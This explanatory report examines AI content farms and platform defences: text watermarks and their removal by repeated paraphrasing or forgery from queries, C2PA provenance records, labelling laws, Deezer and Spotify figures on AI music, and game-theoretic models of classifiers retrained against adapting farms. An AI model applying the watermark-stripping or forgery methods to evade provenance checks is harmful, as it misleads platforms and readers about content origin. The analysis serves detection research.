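A common way to watermark text uses a secret key. Before a language model picks each word, it uses the key and the previous word to divide its vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half, and then favours green words. A person who doesn't know the key would use about 100 green words in a 200-word text, while a watermarked text might contain 140. Fewer than one in ten million human texts of that length would contain that many by chance, so anyone with the key can recognise the watermark, though readers notice nothing. The watermark deliberately increases the TV in the theorem.

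Google's SynthID works similarly for text. It uses a key to give possible next words random scores and favours those with high scores. For images, one neural network makes tiny changes to the pixels and another learns to detect them, even after cropping or compression. SynthID can identify only content from generators that use it, so a negative result doesn't show that a person made the item.

Rewriting can remove a text watermark. In 2023, Sadasivan and colleagues tested a green-word detector that caught 99.8% of watermarked passages with 1% false positives. After another AI model paraphrased the passages once, the detector caught 81% or 55%, depending on the paraphrasing model. After five rounds, which took about 36 seconds per passage, it caught less than 20%. Human raters thought most of the paraphrases kept the meaning well. Newer watermarks may be harder to remove, but a farm that already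 uses AI to write an article can easily have another model rewrite it.

Someone can also forge a watermark. The same researchers sent a watermarked model a million queries, worked out which words it used more often because of the watermark, and used them to write text that the detector wrongly identified as the model's. A farm could use this to get a competitor's honest work labelled as AI.

Under C2PA, a technical standard backed by companies including Adobe and Microsoft, a camera, editing program or AI generator attaches a record of how it made or changed a file. The record includes a hash (a short code calculated from the file's contents) and a digital signature from the company or device that made the record. If someone later alters the file, it no longer matches the hash, and altering the record makes the signature invalid.

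A signed provenance record is hard to fake but easy to lose. A screenshot contains none of the original record, and many apps delete such data when they compress a file. The picture then looks like any of the billions of pictures that never had a record. Even a valid signature shows only where a file came from. Someone could photograph an AI image on a screen with a C2PA camera, and the photograph would have a valid record.

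Watermarks and signed records can support each other. A watermark that survives a screenshot can hold an ID number, which the platform can then use to find the missing record in a database.

Watermarking is less reliable for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If a program adds the watermark after the model has made the picture, the user can delete that step. Developers can instead train a model to watermark all its output, but further training can weaken or erase the watermark. Sixteen of the 26 generators in the benchmark by Ding and colleagues are open-source, so a farm has many to choose from. Their pictures might be slightly worse, but that may not matter much to a farm that earns a few cents per item.

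Platforms should be careful about treating a watermark as a warning sign. Honest creators who use a commercial generator will probably leave the watermark in place, while content farms have a reason to remove it. Reducing payments for everything with a watermark would mostly penalise people who weren't hiding anything.

Detectors can also learn to rely on watermarks without their developers intending it. *RobustSora* (2025) tested ten models on AI videos before and after removing the watermarks. Accuracy fell by 5 to 8 percentage points after removal, so the models had apparently been relying partly on the watermarks.

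### Why would a farm admit it?

Platforms could avoid much of this work if creators labelled their own AI content. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) models a creator's decision whether to do so. In the model, viewers value an item less if it has an AI label, but they lose more trust if the platform catches the creator hiding the use of AI. The creator weighs the certain loss in value from labelling against the risk of getting caught.

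Suppose a video earns $100 without an AI label, $80 with one, and $50 if the platform discovers that the creator concealed the use of AI. If the platform catches 80% of concealed AI videos, concealment earns $60 on average, so the creator earns more by adding the label. If the platform catches only 28%, the average recall of the image detectors that Yu and colleagues tested, concealment earns $86 on average. The platform would then need to fine creators more than $21 for each concealed video it catches to make labeling more profitable.

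Penalties work less well on farms, because a farm that uses disposable accounts has no reputation to protect and can abandon an account instead of paying a fine. Farms can also avoid AI labels by hiring actors, as the political network on YouTube did.

Wu and colleagues find that mandatory disclosure is best for a platform only when AI is moderately good and saves a moderate amount of money. If AI is poor, the rule mostly discourages people from using it. If AI is very good, the label drives viewers away from content they would have liked, and the platform does best by giving up enforcement. Creators as a group lose from the rule even when the platform gains. In this model, as in several earlier ones, each creator makes only one item, so the results apply more to ordinary creators than to farms.

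Governments have started to require labels regardless of whether platforms want them.

| Place | Main duty | In effect from |
|---|---|---|
| China | AI services add visible and hidden labels, and platforms check for them | September 1, 2025 |
| European Union | AI providers mark output in a form that software can read, and publishers disclose deepfakes and some text | August 2, 2026 |
| California | Large AI providers put hidden marks in images, video and audio | August 2, 2026 |
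| California | Large platforms show users any provenance data they find | January 1, 2027 |

China's rules place the most direct duties on platforms. A platform must check each file's metadata for a hidden label and, if it finds one, tell users that the item is AI-generated. If there is no hidden label but the uploader says the item is AI-made, the platform describes it as possibly AI-generated. If the platform only detects traces of AI, it describes the item as suspected of being AI-generated. This is a sensible way to handle uncertain evidence, because a wrong guess leads to a cautious label instead of a removal.

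Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI generators to add machine-readable marks to their output. Under an amendment that negotiators agreed in May 2026, providers whose generators were already on the market had until December 2, 2026 to add the marks. Anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must also disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A content farm could claim this exception by naming an editor, and a regulator would have to show that no real review took place.

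California's AI Transparency Act covers generators with more than a million monthly users and doesn't apply to text. The legislature postponed its January 2026 start and added the duties for platforms. From 2027, large platforms also may not knowingly strip provenance data from files, and websites that offer AI models for download may not knowingly host generators that leave out the required marks. The hosting rule is aimed at the open-weight gap, but it can't stop farms from using or modifying copies they have already downloaded.

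## How well have platform defences held so far?

Platforms have had more success limiting what farms earn than what they upload. The best evidence comes from Deezer, a French music streaming service that has counted fully AI-generated tracks since January 2025. Uploads of these tracks rose ninefold in 17 months. The tracks still account for only 1–3% of streams, and Deezer withholds royalties for most of those streams because it judges them fraudulent.

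### Ninety thousand tracks a day

Deezer first counted about 10,000 AI-generated tracks a day, or 10% of everything it received, according to Music Business Worldwide's *10,000 AI tracks uploaded daily to Deezer*. Deezer (2026) announced in July that the number had reached about 90,000 a day in June, more than half of all uploads on peak days. The first three columns below give the figures Deezer published over this period. The last two are calculated from those figures by division, assuming a share of exactly 50% for June.

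| Date | AI tracks a day | Share of uploads | All tracks a day | Other tracks a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | 10% | 100,000 | 90,000 |
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | 111,000 | 91,000 |
| September 2025 | 30,000 | 28% | 107,000 | 77,000 |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | 147,000 | 97,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 154,000 | 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 170,000 | 95,000 |
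| June 2026 | 90,000 | 50% | 180,000 | 90,000 |

Uploads of other music were about 90,000 a day at both the start and the end of the period, so AI music has added to human music instead of replacing it.

Listening grew much less. In September 2025, Deezer (2025) reported that AI-generated tracks made up about 0.5% of streams and that up to 70% of those streams were fraudulent. At a 70% fraud rate, genuine listening to these tracks was around 0.15% of all streams. By July 2026 the tracks' share of streams had risen to 1–3%. Deezer put fraud at up to 85% of AI streams in 2025, and if that rate still held, genuine listening was between 0.15% and 0.45% of all streams. Both estimates use the maximum fraud rate, so genuine listening may have been higher.

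Deezer also found that 8% of all streams in 2025 were fraudulent. Even if AI tracks had 3% of streams and bots produced 85% of those, AI tracks would account for only about a third of the fraud. Most fake plays on Deezer therefore went to music that its AI detector hadn't flagged, and catching bots probably protects more royalties than catching AI songs.

### From labels to deletion

Deezer first excluded AI-generated tracks from its recommendations and editorial playlists, and in June 2025 it also began labelling albums that contained them. Exclusion hurts farms that need real listeners to discover their songs, but not farms that use bots to stream them. It may even have raised the fraud rate from 70% to 85%, because bots make up a larger share of streams when fewer real listeners come across the music.

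Deezer withholds royalties only for streams it considers fraudulent, whether the song is AI-generated or not, so an AI-generated song with real listeners still earns money. In a Deezer announcement from October 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, Wendel (2026) still described wider demonetisation as a "potential" step. The public would probably support it. In a survey of 9,000 adults that Deezer (2025) commissioned, 69% thought fully AI-generated music should earn less than human-made music.

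Since July 2026, Deezer's policy has been to delete AI-generated tracks that are used for fraud or that nobody has played for six months. The second rule saves Deezer storage but doesn't reduce a farm's income, since unplayed tracks earn nothing. It is also easy to evade, because one of Michael Smith's bots, playing 636 songs a day, could play about 115,000 tracks once each within six months. Deleting tracks used for fraud is a bigger threat, but the farm loses only the cost of replacing each song unless it also loses its account.

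The newest measure is a Deezer filter that lets users remove fully AI-generated music from their search results. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Deezer to Launch AI Music Filter* (2026) reports that Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, told Reuters the filter would launch in December 2026 and wouldn't cover songs made with some AI assistance, which are harder to detect. Deezer already keeps fully AI-generated tracks out of recommendations, so the filter mainly affects people who would otherwise find them by searching.

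### Why did uploads keep rising?

If Deezer's measures had made AI music unprofitable, one would expect uploads to fall. There are several possible reasons why they didn't.

Farms may be uploading to every service at once. Distributors, the companies that deliver songs to streaming services, can send the same track to many services, so leaving Deezer out saves a farm very little. AAA Backstage notes that Deezer's estimate of 107,000 new tracks a day in September 2025 was close to the roughly 99,000 a day that Luminate had counted across all platforms earlier that year, which suggests that most new music goes to nearly every service. If Deezer provided 2% of a farm's income, losing all of that money would give the farm little reason to change what it uploads.

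Uploading is also nearly free. If a song costs one cent to make and deliver and earns 0.3 cents per stream, Smith's average, four streams on any service cover the cost.

Another possibility is that many of the uploaders aren't farms. As song generators improve, more hobbyists may publish songs for their friends or in the hope of being discovered, and withheld royalties wouldn't deter them. Deezer says the main purpose of uploading AI-generated tracks is fraud, but its evidence is about streams, not tracks. Suppose bots play 10 out of 100 AI-generated songs 85 times each, and people play the other 90 songs 150 times in total. Then 85% of the streams are fraudulent but only 10% of the songs are. The headline of The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026) goes on to call most of that music fraud, which doesn't follow from Deezer's figures.

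Finally, the penalties may have been too weak or too recent. The series ends in June 2026, before the deletions began. In October, Deezer again reported nearly 90,000 a day, which could mean that growth had stopped or that the company had reused its summer figure.

The first two reasons seem the most important, and they reinforce each other, since a song that costs almost nothing to make can be worth uploading even if only one service pays for it. The rise in uploads is therefore weak evidence against Deezer's defences, though it does show that one fairly small service can't deter farms by itself.

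It would be a better test if the large services cut payments for AI music at the same time. The Next Web reports that Bandcamp has banned AI music and Tidal has cut royalties for it, while Spotify, Apple Music and Amazon have mostly relied on labels and badges. Tidal and YouTube have since become stricter. If Spotify and Apple Music also stopped paying for AI music and uploads still rose, farms' use of several services could no longer explain the increase.

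### Deezer's detector

Deezer can count only the AI-generated tracks its own detector finds. It has been selling that detector to other companies since January 2026, and both a large, growing number of AI songs and a reputation for accuracy help to sell it.

The detector looks for traces that generators such as Suno and Udio leave in the audio. Deezer says it misses about 2 in every 1,000 AI-generated tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human-made ones. At current volumes, that would mean about 180 missed tracks and fewer than nine wrongly flagged ones a day. But Deezer can measure the miss rate only on songs it already knows are AI-generated. If a new generator leaves different traces, the detector may place its songs among the 90,000 "other" tracks without anyone knowing it had missed them.

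Improvements in Deezer's detector can't explain much of the growth in its count of AI tracks. If the detector had only become better at recognising AI songs that were already arriving, the number of "other" tracks would have fallen and the total would have stayed the same. Instead, the daily total rose by about 80,000 tracks, as much as the AI count did. Deezer can count the tracks it receives without knowing how they were made, so the increase in the total doesn't depend on the detector.

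Deezer's cumulative figures are harder to explain. It tagged 13.4 million AI-generated tracks in 2025, according to Music Business Worldwide's *60,000 AI tracks hit Deezer daily* (2026), and had excluded 42 million from recommendations by the end of August 2026. The difference is 28.6 million tracks in eight months, but even 90,000 a day would add only about 22 million. Deezer may have found songs in its older catalogue that it had missed when they arrived, or counted every track on an album with an AI label.

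The Next Web reports that Apple Music executives say more than a third of the songs uploaded to their service are fully AI-generated. That is lower than Deezer's share, but it makes it unlikely that Deezer has invented or greatly exaggerated the problem.

### AI songs in most people's playlists

*Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026), another company announcement, reported in November 2026 that 57% of people had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists, although 74% of streaming users thought they had none. The 57% figure covers only the roughly 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October and brought their playlists with them, not Deezer's users in general.

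A figure like this is compatible with very little listening. If 0.2% of the songs in people's playlists are AI-generated, and each person has 420 songs chosen independently, the chance of having at least one is

1 − 0.998⁴²⁰ ≈ 57%.

Some of the matches could also be mistakes. A detector that wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 human-made songs would flag at least one song in about 4% of playlists of that size that contain no AI music.

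The finding is more informative about other services than about Deezer, since these people collected their music before switching to Deezer. It suggests that AI-generated songs reach most listeners at least occasionally and that few notice. But people who switch to Deezer may not be typical. If some chose it because they dislike AI music, 57% could be too low for listeners as a whole.

### Spotify's 75 million removals

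In September 2025, Spotify said it had removed more than 75 million "spammy tracks" in the previous 12 months. Its examples of spam included duplicates, mass uploads, very short tracks and titles designed to manipulate search. People can do all of this without AI, so the figure is not a count of AI songs.

In July 2026 a Spotify executive, Sam Duboff, again said that the company had removed over 75 million spammy tracks "in the last year", according to Bandwagon's *Spotify removes over 75 million AI-generated spam tracks*. Spotify repeated the number in October without saying what period it covered, according to EconoTimes' *Spotify Excludes More Than 50 Million Tracks From Recommendations* (2026). Spotify may have removed the same number of tracks in two successive years, or it may have kept repeating an old total.

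Bandwagon also reports that Spotify receives around 100,000 new songs a day, or about 36.5 million a year. Even if Spotify had removed all of them, more than half of the 75 million removals would have been older uploads, unless the daily figure excludes songs that Spotify rejects on arrival. The removal total therefore can't show what share of new spam Spotify catches.

The number of removals shows how well a defence has held only if the total amount of spam is also known. If Spotify removes 75 million spam tracks, its recall is 94% if there were 80 million in total, but 15% if there were 500 million. A higher count next year could mean that the defence had improved or that there was more spam to remove. The same is true of YouTube's channel terminations.

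Spotify has an interest in looking strict because it needs the support of musicians and record labels. That gives it a reason to publish a large removal count, but not an estimate of what remains.

Spotify also excluded more than 50 million "slop or spam" tracks from recommendations during 2026, but they haven't necessarily left the service, as Holt (2026) notes in *Spotify is dancing around its AI 'slop and spam' problem*. Tubefilter quotes a Spotify executive as saying that the company deletes only "egregious" spam. Spotify chooses the tracks using listeners' behaviour, upload patterns, metadata and several outside AI detectors, according to Paul (2026), in *Spotify Removes 75 Million Songs Identified as ‘AI-Generated Slop or Spam’*. The company says that the songs people skipped were consistently the ones it had identified as slop or spam. That would be good evidence that it identified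 them correctly, unless it had used skipping to identify them, which would make the argument circular.

Since September 2026, Spotify has also put an "AI Persona" badge on artists who seem to be invented people, and by default it doesn't recommend their music. Spotify says its reviewers look for photorealistic AI-generated identities, starting with artists above certain audience thresholds. A farm might avoid the badge by using cartoon profile pictures and spreading its songs over hundreds of obscure names, much as Smith spread his plays over thousands of songs, but it would still have to get past the spam filter.

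It is unclear how much people listen to AI music on Spotify. In September 2025, before Spotify had introduced the spam filter it announced that month, Duboff called engagement with fully AI-generated tracks "minimal", according to eWeek's *Spotify Removes 75M AI Spam Tracks in Major Crackdown*. Deezer attributes the low listening figures on its service to excluding AI songs from recommendations, but if Duboff was right, AI music may attract few listeners even without that rule. It would help to know what percentage of listening on Spotify goes to AI music.

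### What appears in people's feeds

Outsiders can't see a platform's total uploads or views, but they can record what it shows them. Kapwing's *AI Slop Report* did this in late 2025 with a new YouTube account, labelling the first 500 Shorts (YouTube's brief vertical videos) by hand. It classed 104 (21%) as AI-generated and 165 (33%) as "brainrot", meaning compulsive, nonsensical video. The two categories seem to overlap, so adding them together would probably count some videos twice.

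All 500 videos came from one account, and YouTube adjusts a feed to what the user has watched. The margin of error on the 21% would be about 4 percentage points if the videos were independent draws from YouTube's recommendations, but that understates the uncertainty here. None of the first 16 videos belonged to either category. A second new account might have received a very different mix, and an account with years of history certainly could. The test also took place before YouTube tightened its payment guidance in July 2026, so it can't show whether that change helped. Repeating the test with 100 accounts before and after a policy change would reveal much more.

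Kapwing also examined the 100 most popular channels in each country. Among those 15,000 channels, it found 278 that published only AI-generated videos, with 63 billion views and estimated earnings of about $117 million a year, according to *Büntetni kezdi a YouTube az értéktelen AI-videókat* (Dömös, 2026). The view counts come from YouTube, but Kapwing took the earnings from a website that multiplies views by a typical advertising rate. For Bandar Apna Dost, a channel about a realistic monkey, the estimate is $4.25 million for 2.07 billion views, or roughly $2 per thousand. That estimate would be the same even if YouTube had stopped paying the channel, so these figures can't show whether YouTube's payment rules work.

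Kapwing sells video-editing software. A striking report brings it publicity, but it profits less directly from a high figure than a company that sells AI detection would.

*Scrolling through ghosts* (Cui, 2026) describes 43 million posts scanned by a browser extension from GPTZero, an AI-detection company, as its users scrolled between February and October 2026. From July to October, the tool flagged 18% of posts on five social networks as AI. The share was 42% on LinkedIn, 25% on Facebook, 13% on X and about 5% on Reddit and YouTube.

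The sample is large but may not be representative. People who install an AI detector may follow different accounts from everyone else, and the overall figure depends on how much they use each network. The average would be 18% if users scanned equal numbers of posts on all five networks, but 22% if they scanned twice as many on LinkedIn as on each of the others, even if the share of AI content on each network stayed the same.

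Longer posts were flagged more often, with 38% of those between 1,000 and 2,000 characters counted as AI. AI may write longer posts, but a detector may also need a certain amount of text to produce a confident result. These results suggest that the tool assessed written text. If so, the 5% for YouTube doesn't conflict with Kapwing's 21% for videos. The 42% for LinkedIn probably includes many users who asked a chatbot to write about their own promotion, which isn't content farming.

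### Which measure answers which question?

The figures measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. Deezer can receive as many AI-generated songs as human ones, send nearly all its listeners to human musicians, and still spend more each year on detection.

| Question | Suitable measure | Evidence so far | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much material does a platform have to check? | Share of uploads | About half at Deezer | Includes songs that nobody plays |
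| How much do people see or hear? | Share of attention | 1–3% of streams at Deezer, 21% of Shorts in Kapwing's test | Bots inflate streams, and Kapwing used one account |
| Does farming still pay? | Share of payouts | Roughly 0.2–0.5% at Deezer | An estimate that depends on Deezer catching the bots |
| Can the platform keep this up? | Cost of defence | Fewer than nine human tracks wrongly flagged a day at Deezer | Leaves out staff, computing and appeals |

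The payout estimate assumes that Deezer pays equally for every stream it considers genuine. After removing the 8% of streams that are fraudulent, AI-generated music's 0.15–0.45% share becomes about 0.2–0.5% of the remaining streams. Any bots that Deezer fails to catch would make the true figure higher.

By these measures, Deezer has contained the harm to listeners and musicians fairly well, but it hasn't stopped the uploads. There is too little evidence to judge the effect on cost. Spotify's removal count has no denominator, and GPTZero's scan measures AI writing by anyone, not only farms, so neither fits neatly into the table.

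Even farms' share of payouts can be a misleading guide to what they will do next, because a farm compares its revenue with its costs. Spotify paid out $10 billion for music in 2024. If AI-generated songs received 0.5% of a pool that size, they would earn $50 million a year, or about $1.50 per song at 90,000 new songs a day. Most songs would earn nothing and a few would earn a lot, but if a song costs a cent to make, the average uploader would still have a strong reason to continue.

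## Does retraining a classifier against an adapting opponent ever settle?

Retraining settles if farms change their output only a little each time the classifier changes. If they react more strongly, the classifier can keep changing forever, either in one direction or in a cycle. Even a classifier that has settled may let most farm videos through.

### Moving first

In 2004, Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues modelled a spammer who alters messages, at some cost, to get past a known filter, and a defender who then adjusts the filter to expect those alterations. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, call this work seminal but point out that each side can adapt only once. The spammer can't respond to the adjusted filter, so the model can't show whether repeated adaptation would settle.

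In 2011, Michael Brückner and Tobias Scheffer treated filtering as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds after seeing it. The first player can do well by predicting the response. Moritz Hardt and colleagues studied a similar game in 2016 under the name strategic classification. For example, a bank chooses a rule for scoring loan applicants, and the applicants then change whatever they can without too much expense or effort.

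Moving first could help a platform that scores videos for polish and pays only for those that reach a minimum score. In a simple example, farm videos score between 0 and 3 without extra effort, and honest videos between 4 and 10. The platform pays $2 per video and each extra point of polish costs $1, so nobody will add more than 2 points.

A bar of 3.5 separates farm videos from honest ones perfectly until the farms respond. They then raise every video that started above 1.5 to 3.5, and it earns money. If the platform retrains by putting the bar halfway between the best farm video and the worst honest one, the bar moves to 3.75, then to 3.875, and approaches 4. Each new bar would have stopped every farm video from the previous round, but once the farms respond again, the videos that started above 2 clear it.

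A platform that planned ahead would set the bar just above 5. Even the best farm videos would need more than 2 extra points, which wouldn't be worth the money. Honest creators whose videos score 4 could still reach the bar by spending a little over $1. The platform would make no mistakes, although some honest creators would have to pay for extra polish.

To choose this bar, the platform has to know how much polish farms can afford. If AI cut the cost of a point to 50 cents for farms but not for honest creators, farms could add up to 4 points, and the bar would have to be above 7. Honest creators whose videos scored below 5 would then give up. Platforms rarely know their opponents' costs this well, which is probably one reason they retrain on recent data instead.

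### When retraining settles

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, work out when retraining settles. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Strategic classification is a special case, because people change their behaviour in response to the classifier.

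Their theorem concerns stable points. A stable point is a classifier that retraining would leave unchanged, because it is already the best fit to the behaviour it provokes. Whether retraining reaches one depends on three numbers:

- The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data moves when the classifier changes. If the classifier's settings move by one unit, the data moves by at most ε units. Perdomo and colleagues measure this with the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that data points would have to travel to turn one dataset into the other.
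- The smoothness, β, limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the settings or the data change. The loss is the measure of error that training tries to reduce.
- The strong convexity, γ, is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards. More curvature holds the best fit more firmly in place.

If θ and θ′ are the settings of two classifiers, and G(θ) is the result of retraining on the data that θ provokes, then

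‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) ‖θ − θ′‖.

Moving the classifier by one unit moves the data by at most ε. This changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ. Because the loss has curvature of at least γ, the best fit then moves by at most εβ/γ. If ε is below γ/β, this factor is less than 1, so each round of retraining brings the classifier closer to a single stable point.

An example with β = γ = 1 shows what happens on either side of that limit. A platform flags videos below a bar θ, and each time it retrains, it sets the bar at the average polish of recent farm output. That is the best fit if the loss for a farm video with polish z is ½(z − θ)². Farms respond to a bar of θ by producing videos with an average polish of 1 + εθ, so

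next bar = 1 + ε × current bar.

| Round | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.9 | ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 2.71 | 3.64 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 4.10 | 7.44 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 6.51 | 25.96 |
| Eventually | 2 | 10 | No limit |

When ε is 0.5, the bar approaches 2, and each round halves the remaining distance. When ε is 0.9, the bar settles at 10, and it takes 44 rounds to get within 1% of that value, compared with 7 rounds when ε is 0.5. When ε is 1.2, every rise in the bar causes a larger rise in polish, so the bar grows without limit.

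Real farms would stop adding polish once it cost more than it earned. The bar might also have a maximum. With a maximum of 10, the bar in the last column would reach it in the seventh round and stay there. Retraining can therefore settle even when ε is above the limit, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. The result in this case would be bad, because the platform would flag every honest video that scored below 10.

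Lowering the cost of adapting can raise ε. In a simulation of credit scoring, Perdomo and colleagues assume that an applicant who changes a feature by m gains θm at a cost of m²/(2ε). The applicant's best choice is to change the feature by εθ, so halving the cost of every change doubles ε. If the same held for farms, halving their costs could raise ε from 0.5 to 1 in the polish example. The bar would then rise by 1 every round and never settle. Generative AI has probably raised ε in this way, since a farm can now rewrite a thousand scripts for very little money.

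Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any of their conditions doesn't hold. In one of their examples, the loss has no curvature, and retraining flips between 1 and −1 forever, however small ε is. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, whose losses generally aren't convex, so the theorem doesn't directly cover them. It is more useful as evidence about what makes retraining unstable than as a test a platform could apply to its own system.

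The guarantee is even weaker when the platform retrains on a limited sample. The proof then requires ε to be less than half of γ/β, and a sample size that grows exponentially with the number of features. Platforms have a lot of data, but it may not be enough because a video has a very large number of features.

### Settling in a bad place

In the polish example with ε = 0.5, the bar settles at 2, which is also the average polish of farm videos. If their polish is spread evenly around the average, half of the farm videos clear the bar. The platform also flags every honest video below 2. The theorem doesn't limit either kind of error.

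A platform can make its classifier settle by making it less responsive. Suppose ε is 1.2 and the engineers add a penalty of ½θ² to the loss, which discourages high bars. Penalties like this are commonly used to keep a model's settings from growing too large. The next bar is then half the average polish of farm videos, or 0.5 + 0.6θ. This stops the runaway growth, and the bar settles at 1.25, but the classifier is poor because the average farm video has a polish of 2.5, twice the height of the bar.

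Perdomo and colleagues do give some reassurance. They distinguish a stable point from an optimal one, which produces the lowest possible loss after everyone has responded. In strategic classification, the optimal point is the one that a platform would choose if it moved first and predicted the response correctly. If the loss is strongly convex and doesn't change too sharply with the data, the two kinds of point are at most

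2Lε/γ

apart, where L limits how quickly the loss changes as the data moves. When ε is small, a platform that simply retrains ends up close to where perfect planning would have taken it.

The theorem doesn't cover the example where the bar crept up to 4, when one just above 5 would have stopped all the farms, because the halfway rule doesn't minimise the kind of smooth loss the theorem requires. Real payment rules have a similar problem, since a tiny change in a video's score can decide whether it earns full payment or nothing.

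Even an optimal point is optimal only for the loss the platform chose, and a loss based on error rates doesn't account for how much farms upload. Retraining also can't improve a detector beyond the limit set by the total variation distance between human and AI output.

### What if the farms get a new generator?

The theorem assumes that the opponent's response rule never changes. Farms may change their output only in response to a change in the classifier. Perdomo and colleagues state that using the same classifier at two different times must produce the same data. A new video generator breaks this assumption because farms can make better videos even if the platform keeps the same classifier.

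In the polish example with ε = 0.5, a new generator might raise the average polish of a farm video, before farms respond to the bar, from 1 to 2. The bar is at 2 when the generator comes out, and the average farm video jumps to 3. Retraining moves the bar to 3, then 3.5, and eventually to 4. If the platform retrains every week, the bar covers 99% of the distance from 2 to 4 in seven weeks. If it retrains every month, that takes seven months, and another generator may well have come out by then.

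The gap between the bar and farm videos can stay constant even if the farms' tools keep improving. Suppose better tools raise the starting level of polish by 0.1 every round. The bar never settles, but after a while it rises by 0.2 per round and the average farm video stays 0.2 above it. This could be good enough for users, provided that honest creators' videos improve at a similar rate. If they don't, the bar will eventually rise above their videos.

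A generator that makes farms more responsive is a greater threat. If it raised their responsiveness, ε, from 0.5 to 1.2, the bar would never settle, and retraining more often would only make it rise faster.

The theorem also assumes that the platform has correct labels for its training data. In practice, a platform learns mostly about the farms it catches. If it labels all other videos honest, each round of retraining uses the farm videos that evaded detection as examples of legitimate work. The platform can reduce this problem by having people review a random sample of the videos its classifier approved, but reviewers cost money and make mistakes.

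### Going round in circles

A contest can also cycle without settling, as in matching pennies. Two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. Whatever they show, the loser would have won by showing the other side.

A platform and a farm can end up in the same position. In this example, the farm makes either stories or cartoons, and the platform can closely check only one format without flagging too many honest creators. The table shows what the farm earns per video.

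| | Farm makes stories | Farm makes cartoons |
|---|---|---|
| Platform checks stories | $0 | $1 |
| Platform checks cartoons | $3 | $0 |

If the platform checks stories, the farm switches to cartoons. The platform then retrains on the cartoons and checks those instead, so the farm goes back to stories. As long as the platform stays one step behind, the farm's earnings alternate between $1 and $3 per video, for an average of $2.

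The platform can do better by choosing at random which format to check, favoring the more profitable one. If it checks stories with probability ¾ and cartoons with probability ¼, a story earns the farm an average of ¼ × $3, or 75 cents. A cartoon earns ¾ × $1, also 75 cents, so the farm gains nothing by switching formats. An even split would work less well, because the farm could make only stories and earn an average of $1.50 per video.

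Dritsoula and colleagues reach the same conclusion in a much more general model, where the defender can choose any classifier and must balance missed attacks against false alarms. They find that the defender must randomise, and should do so among simple rules that each flag anything worth more than a certain amount to the attacker. The attacker's best reply is essentially to imitate the kinds of normal behaviour that benefit it most.

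In their model, attackers keep their reward even if the defender catches them, as when an app earns money before an app store removes it. That fits farms that collect advertising income before the platform removes their content. Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings Under Uncertainty*, let the reward depend on detection, which fits a platform that withholds payment. They also allow for a defender who doesn't know exactly what the attacker wants. The defender still needs to randomise in this second model.

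They also describe a simple way to do it. The platform gives each type of video a probability of being flagged, draws a random number between 0 and 1, and flags every type whose probability is at least as high as that number. In the example above, a draw of 0.6 would flag only stories, while a draw of 0.2 would flag both stories and cartoons. Knowing all the probabilities wouldn't help a farm unless it could also predict the draw.

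On a real platform, a farm could post the same story repeatedly, and if the platform made a new draw for every upload, the story would get through once in every four attempts. The platform could prevent this by keeping the same draw for each account and for near-copies of the same video. Honest creators might also object if the platform paid for one video but not for a similar one because of a random number. Choosing at random which channels a person reviews would probably be easier to justify, since the reviewer could still give reasons for the decision.

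Using several different classifiers has some of the same advantages. A farm that has learned to get past one may still fail against another, and it can't easily tell which one caught it.

### Why do some models settle and others cycle?

The two kinds of model differ in how abruptly the opponent responds. In the theorem, a small change in the classifier leads to a small change in the data. In matching pennies, the farm switches formats completely as soon as the other format earns slightly more. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example, in which the correct prediction is 1 if the classifier's setting is below ½ and 0 otherwise. Retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable point exists. The best choice is to keep the setting at ½.

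A single farm may well respond this abruptly, but a thousand farms with different costs and skills probably wouldn't all switch at once, so their overall response would be smoother. Settling is therefore more likely on a platform with many independent farms than on one with a single large opponent or hundreds of operators who all copy the same tutorial.

Smooth responses can still lead to cycles if each side overreacts. Suppose a classifier puts a weight of θ on synthetic voices as a sign of farming. The more weight it gives them, the more farms stop using them, so the best weight after retraining is 1 − 1.2θ. Starting from 0, the weight goes to 1, −0.2, 1.24 and then about −0.49, with each swing larger than the last. A negative weight means synthetic voices have become a sign of honesty, because farms have abandoned them and ordinary creators haven't.

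This platform could fix the problem by changing its classifier more slowly. If it moves the weight only halfway to the new best fit each time, the weight goes from 0 to 0.5, then 0.45, then 0.455, and settles almost immediately. Slower retraining wouldn't help in the polish example with ε = 1.2, because the bar keeps moving in the same direction and would still rise without limit, only more slowly. A platform needs to know whether its classifier is swinging back and forth or falling further behind, because the right response to one could make the other worse.

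### Looking for a stable point directly

If retraining doesn't settle, the platform could try to calculate a stable point instead. This is simple algebra when the classifier has only one threshold to set, but *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that it can be practically impossible when there are many settings.

When the ratio εβ/γ is below 1, ordinary retraining finds the stable point, though it takes longer as the ratio approaches 1. Once the ratio is slightly above 1, finding even an approximate stable point can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. Computer scientists call such problems PPAD-complete. They always have a solution, but nobody knows an efficient way to find it in every case, and most experts doubt that there is one.

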